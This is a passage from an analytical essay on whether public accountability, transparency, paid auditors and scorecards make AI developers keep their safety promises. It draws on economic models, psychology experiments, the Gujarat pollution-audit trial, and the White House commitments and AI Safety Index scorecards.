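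In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. Saunders thought the clause mostly unrealistic. OpenAI would have to give up its chance to build AGI first just when AGI was close, and OpenAI itself decides whether the other project is safety-conscious enough.

Askell and colleagues acknowledged limits of their analysis. They assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first, although companies that enter later sometimes do better. They treated cooperation as all or nothing, and they assumed that each company knows exactly what the other has done. In practice, even a rival with technical staff may not be able to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement. Modeling a single round of the game also makes cooperation look harder than it would be among companies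 that deal with one another for years.

### When a promise is worth keeping

A public promise changes a developer's incentives only if breaking it costs something. Let p be the chance that outsiders detect a broken promise, R the loss of reputation if they do, and G the gain from breaking it. A company that cares only about these quantities keeps the promise when

p × R > G.

The following numbers are hypothetical. If the chance of detection, p, is 0.5 and the loss if caught, R, is 40, the expected loss from breaking the promise is 20. The company keeps its promise if the gain from breaking it is 10, but breaks it if the gain is 30. An audit that raises the chance of detection to 0.9 raises the expected loss to 36, so the company would keep its promise even at a gain of 30. A fine of 30 for companies that get caught has the same effect without better detection, because it raises the expected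 loss to 35. If the gain is 50, the company keeps its promise only with both the audit and the fine, which together raise the expected loss to 63.

Competition mainly affects G, the gain from skipping a promised test. This gain is probably largest when a rival is close behind, which is also when the race model predicts the least safety. A promise that a company kept easily while it was far ahead is therefore weak evidence of what it will do later. Observers can better judge whether reputation restrains a developer by looking at promises that have become hard to keep.

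The reputational loss may also fall below 40. If every leading developer has broken a similar promise, a disappointed customer has no better alternative. A company that openly revises a promise may also lose much less than one caught cheating, whether or not the revision is justified. The value of p depends on evidence that would expose the developer, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

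The inequality also assumes that a company acts only on a calculation of its own interests, which is too pessimistic about some of the people who run companies. Askell and colleagues deliberately made a similar simplification to study something like a worst case. They did not believe that companies care only about profit, and warned that treating them as if they did could help make it true.

### Watching decisions and watching results

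In the models so far, a better-informed audience has always strengthened the incentive to behave well. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that this can fail when the person being observed wants to look competent. Prat's examples came from politics, fund management and company boards, but the simplest version of the model is easy to apply to an AI company.

In a simple example, a safety manager must either hold back a new model or release it. Half of all models are dangerous enough to hold back. Half of all managers are able, and nobody, including the manager herself, knows whether she is one of them. An able manager always recognises a dangerous model but is right about a sound one only half the time. A less able manager guesses every time.

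Suppose first that the board learns only whether her decision was right. Her best policy is to follow her impression, which is right five times in eight. A correct decision raises the board's belief that she is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a mistake lowers it to 1/3. Following her impression therefore serves both her reputation and the company's interest in good decisions.

Now let the board see the decision as well as the result. If it expects her to follow her impression, it will draw these conclusions about the chance that she is able:

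| Decision | The model was dangerous | The model was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Released | 0 | 1/2 |

Holding a model back never makes the manager look worse than releasing it, and sometimes makes her look better. She therefore has a reason to hold back every model, even those she thinks are sound. If she does, she is right only half the time, so the extra transparency has made her decisions worse. It also leaves the board unable to learn anything about her ability, because an able manager and a poor one now behave identically.

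In this version the manager conforms by being too cautious. If able managers were instead distinguished by recognising sound models, the same reasoning would lead her to release everything. Scrutiny pushes her towards whatever her audience expects of an able manager, which could easily be the riskier choice if the audience is investors who associate competence with speed.

Transparency about decisions does not always have this effect. If an able manager also recognised sound models at least three times in four, she could still do best by following her impression, even when the board sees her decisions. The board would then gain from seeing them, because it would learn more about her. The harm arises when one choice is much better evidence of ability than the other.

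Visible results also protect against conformity, since a manager who ignores her own impression risks an obvious failure. Prat found that when an audience sees results less reliably, it can be better off seeing less of the decisions too. A government's health reform, for instance, is visible at once, but voters may wait years to learn whether it worked. Frontier AI seems an even harder case, because if a developer takes a 1% risk of disaster and nothing happens, the outcome looks the same as if it had taken no risk. The public can read the developer's safety framework and list of tests, but it can rarely tell whether they prevented anything.

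One response is to delay disclosure. Prat noted that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. A developer could likewise publish its internal safety advice some time after a release, so that advisers could speak freely but still expect readers to judge them. This is of little use if the release itself could cause a disaster, because the advice would be published too late to prevent it.

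The effect also does not require a large audience, since a single board can produce it. This raises a problem for Habryka's preference for a small group that watches very closely. Prat pointed to an American finding that pension funds, whose professional clients discuss strategy with the managers, performed worse than mutual funds, whose many small investors mostly look at yearly returns. The finding fits the theory, but Prat claimed only a potential link, and the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

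The manager in this model gains nothing from a good decision except reputation, and the board cannot pay her according to results. A developer also has its customers, revenue and own safety to consider, which give it other reasons to decide well. The model therefore fits an employee or an official better than a whole company. Prat also analysed a version in which experts know something about their own ability, and found a weaker incentive to conform but the same main results.

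### Honest advisers and silent companies

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who has the same goals as her listener, and so has an immediate reason to tell the truth. But the listener suspects that she may be biased towards one decision, so giving the advice a biased adviser would give damages her reputation even when that advice is correct. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

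A safety researcher who finds a worrying test result could be in this position. If the public thinks that some researchers raise the alarm over everything, a true warning may make her look like one of them, so she might stay quiet. Her silence would then not reassure anyone who understood her situation. When Morris let the adviser and the listener meet repeatedly, the adviser cared about her reputation only because she wanted the listener to take her later advice seriously. A researcher might similarly stay quiet about a moderate danger so that people would believe her about a greater one.

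Habryka argued, without a formal model, that misunderstanding drives a well-meaning organisation into silence. In Morris's model, concern for reputation alone causes a similar loss of candour, even though the adviser and listener have identical aims. A developer differs from Morris's adviser because it profits from a release whose risks fall partly on others, so it also has a financial motive to mislead. The model applies more directly to employees and outside experts who share the public's interest in safety.

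Concern for reputation can also lead experts to take unpopular positions. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, found circumstances in which unbiased experts do this deliberately. Someone who hears an AI researcher make an alarming or dismissive statement therefore cannot tell from these models in which direction concern for reputation has influenced it.

Punishing a company for misleading statements may also lead it to disclose less. If a company advertises its good results and keeps quiet about the bad ones, critics may catch it and punish it. It can avoid this by disclosing either everything or nothing, and if the bad results are damaging enough, it may be better off disclosing nothing.

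Another illustrative calculation shows how this could happen to a developer. Suppose that publishing a safety finding earns the company credit worth 5, and that it loses 20 if the audience misreads the finding. At a 10% chance of misreading, the expected loss is 2, so the company publishes. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is 10, so it stays silent. The credit and the expected loss are equal at 25%. If critics treated every misread or incomplete disclosure as deceit, and the loss rose to 60, the expected loss at a 10% chance would be 6, and the company would stay silent.

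This gives Habryka's spiral a more exact form. The spiral requires that silence now make misreading more likely next time, so that a company's chance of being misread rises from 10% to above 25%. Neither the calculation nor the models show that silence has this effect. The calculation does suggest two ways out. Competent intermediaries could reduce the chance of misreading by explaining findings to the public, or a law could penalize silence. At a 50% chance of misreading, publishing leaves the company 5 worse off on balance, so any penalty above 5 would make it publish.

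### How to pay an auditor

In the promise example, an audit raised the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.9. That assumes the auditor does a thorough job, and good audits of advanced AI are expensive. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked how a government should reward private regulators for thorough work. They modelled a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to check that they meet those targets.

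A regulator in the model can invest in good detection methods, at a cost of 1, or save the money and detect nothing. Companies see its choice before they decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only if their regulator has invested. The government can offer a bounty, which pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company, or what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, which pays every regulator except those that miss unsafe conduct they should have caught.

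The main example sets the payment at 1.2 and gives a regulator that invests a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. The regulator's payoffs are then as follows, with the figure for investing before the figure for not investing:

| How the companies behave | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 or 0 | 0.2 or 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 or 0 | −0.57 or 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 or 0 | 0.2 or 0 |

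Under the bounty, a regulator never profits from investing in better oversight. The return is worst when the investment does the most good, because a regulator that deters companies from unsafe conduct has nobody left to catch. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, the regulator profits from investing when companies adjust their conduct to it, so the government pays for deterrence whether or not anyone misbehaves. In this example, the payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of better oversight.

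Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that copy whichever of their peers are doing best. The bounty had a negligible effect on safety. The vigilant incentive made companies considerably safer where society would want them to be, but it did not always work. Once companies are always safe, a regulator earns 1.2 by doing nothing and 0.2 by investing, so it may become complacent and let unsafe conduct return.

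A reputation system can unintentionally act as a bounty for finding wrongdoing. If the public trusts the auditors who expose the most wrongdoing, and that trust brings them future work, an auditor whose clients behave well gets little credit and may even exaggerate a fault to have something to report. Letting companies set the fee creates the opposite risk, because they may pay more to regulators they expect to be lenient. To get good audits, the public would have to reward auditors for being right, including when they find nothing wrong.

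Better detection could also strengthen voluntary agreements between developers, because those who broke them would be more likely to get caught. Bova and colleagues suggested that private regulators might enforce such agreements alongside the government's targets. They cautioned that the agreements could not replace the targets, because the companies making them would ignore harm to outsiders.

Stricter regulation is not always better in this model, because it can slow down work that society would prefer to have sooner. One illustration uses estimates for large language models that centre on a 50% risk of disaster and a fourfold gain in speed from skipping precautions. With these estimates, most regulation is excessive in the model because the gain in speed outweighs the risk. That conclusion assumes that a disaster harms only the company that caused it. When the researchers added large harms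 to outsiders, overregulation stopped being an important concern. The basic version is therefore unreliable for disasters that could kill people unconnected to the company.

The simulation has other weaknesses as a model of frontier AI. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that there are only a few frontier developers, and that these may plan ahead instead of copying successful peers. The vigilant incentive also works only if the government discovers what the auditor missed, which always happens in the model. A real government would need enough expertise and access to monitor the developers itself. Otherwise, it would keep paying auditors who found nothing because they had not looked.

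## Experiments on accountability, transparency and paid auditors

Formal models assume that people work out how an audience will judge them and act accordingly. Psychologists have tested what people actually do, typically by asking participants for a judgement and telling some of them that they will have to justify it to someone afterwards. Philip Tetlock did much of this work. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, he assumed that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they are accountable to. They can win approval by thinking harder or, with less effort, by agreeing with the audience.

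### When an audience makes people think harder

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments to find out when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. They concluded that it produces self-critical thought only under fairly specific conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what their audience already thinks. The audience must be reasonably well informed, care about accuracy and judge how people reached the decision, whatever the outcome.

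Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, had tested the reasoning behind some of these conditions. Participants gave opinions on political questions. Some expected to justify them to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to someone whose views they did not know. Those who knew the audience's views shifted their own opinions towards those views, which saved them from having to think the question through. Those who did not know had to prepare for objections from any direction and thought about the question in more complex ways. People who had already committed to an opinion spent most of their effort defending it.

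The timing of the warning matters too. In an earlier experiment by Tetlock, participants read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. People tend to give too much weight to whatever evidence they read first. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake and remembered more of the evidence. Telling participants only after they had read the evidence did not help.

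Accountability can also do harm. Hall (2015) lists studies that link it to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. And it can change what people say without changing what they think. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) distinguish between intelligence analysts shifting their public position to suit an audience and becoming more self-critical or more self-justifying in private. Similarly, an AI developer might test a model more carefully, or might only describe the same tests more attractively.

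### Which conditions a developer meets

A developer that answers to the general public meets few of the favourable conditions. It knows in advance that the public will react to its decisions, but by the time people hear of a new model, the company has usually decided to release it and may have promised it to customers and investors. The experiments suggest that the company will then focus on defending its decision.

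Few members of the public know enough about AI testing to raise an objection that an engineer would have to prepare for. The public's views are also fairly easy to find out. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock pointed out that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters. A large company can do the same, and once it knows which assurances people find comforting, it can offer them without re-examining anything.

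The public has no single view. Some people fear a catastrophe, others worry about their jobs and others want the next product sooner. In practice, a company can give each group a different message, so it faces several audiences with known views instead of one with unknown views. If it had to satisfy all of them in one document, it might have to think about objections from every side.

A developer can more easily let outsiders judge its process than its outcomes, since it can publish its tests and the reasoning behind a release. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that show benefits from judging people by their process, but also points to gaps in that research. An obvious danger of this approach is the accountability trap, in which employees master the procedure but not the work.

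All of these experiments concern individuals, and a company's employees answer mainly to their managers. A safety researcher who knows that the chief executive wants a release in March has an audience with known views, the condition that led Tetlock's participants to agree with their audience. Working professionals seem to respond to this pressure too. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

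This complicates Habryka's argument for a small, trusted group. Such a group could be well informed and examine the company's reasoning closely. But an organisation that picks people it trusts will usually know what they think, and can prepare a justification that will satisfy them. An outside panel would come closer to the favourable conditions if it had taken no position and reviewed the case before the company decided.

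### Committees with an audience

Developers also make important decisions in groups, such as boards and safety committees. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) studies what happens when outsiders can watch such a group. In its model, committee members receive private information, discuss it and vote. Some have more accurate information than others, and all want to appear competent. Outsiders see either the decision alone, the decision and each member's vote, or the decision, the votes and the discussion.

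An invented example shows how an audience could lead to mistakes. Suppose a committee of three must answer a yes-or-no question. One member always knows the answer, and the other two are each independently right 60% of the time. In private, those two can admit they are unsure, so the committee follows the expert and never makes a mistake. In public, neither wants to look ignorant, so all three speak with equal confidence and the majority decides. The committee is then wrong whenever both of the less informed members are wrong, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

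Fehrler and Hughes tested the model's predictions in a laboratory, and they largely held. Transparency made committees worse at combining what their members knew, both when they talked and when they voted, and their error rates differed sharply from those of secret committees. This happened even though participants revealed more in public than the model predicted.

The participants received their information without having to work for it, though, so they could not respond to an audience by preparing better. Prat's theory allows for that response, and he later helped look for it in a real committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. The committee had long recorded its meetings, but most members did not know that the Federal Reserve kept the transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve disclosed that the transcripts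 existed and agreed to publish them after about five years. Members had spoken as if in private until then, but afterwards they knew that outsiders would eventually read what they said.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared the discussions before and after this change, using software that sorts the words in each speech into topics. To separate the effect of publicity from that of changes in the economy over those years, they compared newer members with experienced ones. New members have more of a reputation to make, so publicity should affect them more, while changes in the economy should affect everyone.

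Hansen and colleagues found evidence of both better preparation and more conformity. Newer members covered more topics and cited more data when they assessed the economy, but they were less independent when they debated how to respond. To compare the two effects, the researchers measured how much a member's choice of topics influenced what others said later. The results suggested that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. This is evidence about the quality of the discussion, and it does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

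The results from the laboratory and the Federal Reserve differed partly because only the central bankers could prepare more. Members of a developer's safety committee can also choose how carefully to read the test results. But the Federal Reserve transcripts recorded everything the central bankers said, and many eventual readers were economists. A company that writes its own public summary has much less reason to fear that a reader will notice a badly prepared argument.

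### Gujarat's pollution auditors

An auditor can supply expertise that most of the public lacks, but often depends on the audited company for income. In the Indian state of Gujarat, this dependence made pollution audits nearly worthless. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported a two-year randomised trial that changed the auditors' incentives. They ran it with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

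In 1996, the state's High Court introduced a scheme that required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The trial covered plants whose auditors were private firms. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the court required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

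Under these rules, auditors still had a reason to please their clients, because a reputation for leniency could bring them more work. The plants that disclosed a price paid an average of 24,000 rupees (then about $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

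The trial included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
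3. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors earned the accuracy bonus for a correct reading, whether the plant was clean or dirty. The bonus therefore avoided the main fault of the bounty that Bova and colleagues modelled, which rewarded a regulator only for catching a violator.

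### Honest reports and cleaner plants

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% fell within that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

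The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some remained, since auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report a legal reading at a plant under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues had pollution measured at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread) lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the difference comes from a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate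 to 0.11, although the plants' past records suggest the extreme readings were genuine.

Even so, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator's pattern of enforcement helps explain why. It threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold. The plants that cleaned up were therefore the ones with the most to lose from an honest report. This fits the idea that better detection deters misconduct only when a serious penalty follows.

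The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on one another. An auditor who received a higher fee without repeat readings could keep the money without reporting more accurately. If there were repeat readings but no random assignment, auditors would still hope that the plant would hire them again.

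The researchers estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but described these figures as far from definitive. They also warned that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### More inspections, little improvement

At the same time, the researchers tested a simpler remedy, more frequent government inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the same regulator to double the inspection rate at plants randomly selected from a sample of 960. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random.

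An early version of the paper by Duflo and colleagues found that the selected plants were more than twice as likely as the others both to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit, and the selected plants complied only slightly more than the others.

The random visits mostly went to plants that the regulator had good reason to leave alone. When it could choose, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to pollute most. Duflo and colleagues estimated from a simulation that the regulator's chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. The regulator achieved this with poor information about pollution, and the researchers calculated that better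 monitoring would reduce emissions further.

Random selection worked better in the audit trial because the colleges used it to check whether auditors told the truth. Auditors could not predict which readings the colleges would repeat, so they had to be careful with all of them. Inspectors trying to find the worst polluters, by contrast, needed to follow their suspicions. An outside body that monitored AI developers might need both random re-checks of the evaluators and the freedom to investigate wherever something looked wrong. The number of inspections it carried out would be a poor measure of whether it was doing any good.

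### From factories to AI companies

The conflict of interest is probably the part of the Gujarat evidence that applies best to AI. Duflo and colleagues, who ran the audit trial, wrote that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of, and they believed that all such markets had the same core problem. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can reward leniency, as a textile mill can. The failure of Gujarat's rotation rules and decertification threats also suggests that outsiders should check who controls the auditor's next contract before they rely on a list of safeguards.

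The remedy would be harder to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so random assignment could keep an auditor's income from depending on any one client's goodwill. There are only a few frontier developers, and an evaluator assigned to one will probably hope to work with it again. Evaluators also need time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments for markets where learning about a client takes a lot of work, such as financial auditing, but longer assignments also give the two sides more time to become friendly. They noted that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect a reputation for accuracy, though they concluded from recent American experience that this was not enough without oversight.

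Measurement is another difficulty. The colleges could sample the same chimney and compare the result with a numerical limit. A second team can also rerun a test on an AI model, which is easier in one respect because a stored copy of the model does not change between visits as a factory's emissions do. But two competent teams may disagree about whether the test would reveal a danger. If a bonus depended on matching the second team's result, both teams might settle on a narrow test that always gave the same answer and missed the danger.

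The Gujarat plants also had a regulator that could shut them down. In the year before the trial, it had cut off power or water to about one in ten of them. The plants were small or medium-sized, with reported capital of less than about $2 million, and could not easily have fought back. A frontier developer has far more money for lawyers and lobbying, so an honest report about it might lead to a much weaker response.

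Finally, none of these studies examined people in the kind of race Saunders describes. Students in a laboratory lose little by admitting that they are unsure, and the Federal Reserve has no competitor in setting American interest rates. The Gujarat plants did compete, and pollution controls raised their costs, but a mill that spent more on cleaning its waste water did not expect to lose its industry permanently to a rival. An AI developer may believe that delaying a model carries that risk.

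## Scorecards of public promises, and how the public reacts

People who want to know whether an AI developer keeps its word rarely have an independent check like the one in Gujarat, where the engineering colleges could repeat an auditor's reading at the same chimney. Instead, they have to compare what the company has published with what it promised. Several groups of researchers and campaigners now do this for many companies at once and turn the results into scores or grades. These scorecards give the public a standard and a judgement that it could hardly produce by itself, but most of the information still comes from the companies.

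### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have insiders and outsiders attack their models to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
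3. protect unreleased model weights;
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. study risks to society;
8. use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody had the job of monitoring them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on their evidence of keeping these promises by the end of 2024. They first turned the loosely worded commitments into yes-or-no questions. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions, about cybersecurity, detecting insider threats, and limiting staff access. The eight commitments produced 30 questions, all of which reuse the commitments' wording.

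Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They used only documents the company had released, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company earned a point only if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

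The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and the other ten averaged about 40%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what companies would have done anyway, and the study cannot separate that from any effect of the promise.

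### What a zero means

The study measures demonstrated compliance, meaning whether a company has shown that it kept its promises. A company scored zero if it broke a promise, but also if it kept the promise and published nothing about it. A company could therefore have guarded its model weights perfectly and still scored zero for security, even though only the sixth commitment required public reporting.

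Companies often have good reason to keep their security measures secret, since a detailed description could help someone steal a model's weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for weight security, and that at least one company met each of the three indicators. Other companies could probably disclose as much without making theft easier.

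Treating silence as failure also gives companies a reason to publish, since silence earns them a public zero. This incentive may be weak, as Apple could presumably tolerate its score of 13%.

The scoring can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

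Some promises did not fit the companies that made them. The average score for watermarking was 92%, but many companies passed only because they made no audio or image models that needed a watermark. The average among the eight that did was 84%. Companies that largely do not develop models scored zero on weight security, though they had little to protect. The ranking is therefore better for comparing the leading developers with one another than for comparing them with a business software firm.

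The individual indicators also show which promises are easy to keep. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Such reports also serve as advertising. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. No company earned the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology, its limitations and its impact, the promise that would have done most to help the public judge competently.

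Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role in the industry, and let the public check the results. For example, a company might publish a report six months after signing that states what it did for each promise and what it would not have done otherwise. This would begin to show whether the promises changed the company's behavior, which their scores leave open, but it would still rely on the company's own account.

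### Letter grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than a single set of promises. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using company documents, tests of the models and journalism. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that developers seldom disclose, such as their financial ties to outside evaluators.

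Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The 37 indicators had no fixed weights, so each expert decided what mattered most. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0.

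The table compares the results with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the edition published the previous December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
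| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

Small changes in this table mean little. OpenAI lost a grade because its score fell by 0.03, and one passage of the July edition still gives it a C+. If four experts grade a domain and one changes a C to a B, the company's overall score rises by about 0.04. Between the two editions, two experts left the panel, one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is harder to explain this way.

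In the July edition's most important finding, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger limits. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. One reviewer objected that such conditions excuse each developer from strict safeguards whenever its rivals lack them. This is close to the collective action problem Askell and colleagues described.

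This finding barely shows in the grades. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic rose from C+ to B− and Meta from D+ to C−, while OpenAI stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C. In the same edition, one reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's grade probably rose anyway because the domain also rewards detailed definitions, threat models and clear responsibilities, and the reviewers judged its framework the most detailed. Because the grade is an average, a company can make up for a weaker promise with a better document, and the grade alone doesn't show whether the company kept a particular promise.

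No company scored above D+ for existential safety. The reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. No company had tested the model under review in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people cause real harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ in risk assessment.

### A campaigner's scorecard

The Future of Life Institute advocates AI regulation, so it is not a neutral observer. Its press release for the December edition, Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies faced less regulation than restaurants and lobbied against binding standards. In February 2026, the institute launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI safety rules.

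The institute's position also affects what it measures. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A developer could reasonably disagree with the ban and lose marks for it. Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's survey.

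Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that several members of the panel are prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Stuart Russell, said in a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the July edition of its index that companies now planned to release systems even when it was "demonstrably unsafe to do so". The index's own finding is only that companies had weakened promises to pause. But the institute publishes its evidence alongside the grades, so a sceptical reader can accept the record of what the companies changed and ignore the panel's opinion of it.

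Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which Mistral said lets its business customers build the safety controls they need. It added that having a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models under independent scrutiny are a check on it.

The objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a provider stops customers from retraining a model to disable its safeguards, which is much harder once customers have their own copy. In December, the Future of Life Institute had also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. But Mistral had published no safety framework, and a company that releases its models' weights can still publish one. Mistral also did badly on a scorecard that rewards openness.

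### A fall in transparency, and a new yardstick

That scorecard comes from researchers at Stanford and other American universities, who rate companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many AI products are built on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the number of users. Two of the researchers had also worked on the White House study, which used similar methods.

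The average score on the index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Mistral scored slightly higher than those two and earned none of the 34 points for disclosing what went into its model. The researchers assessed Mistral Medium 3, which was not one of the company's open models.

The researchers had rewritten most of the test before the score fell from 58 to 40, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for stating that its language model generated text, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also graded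 Chinese companies for the first time.

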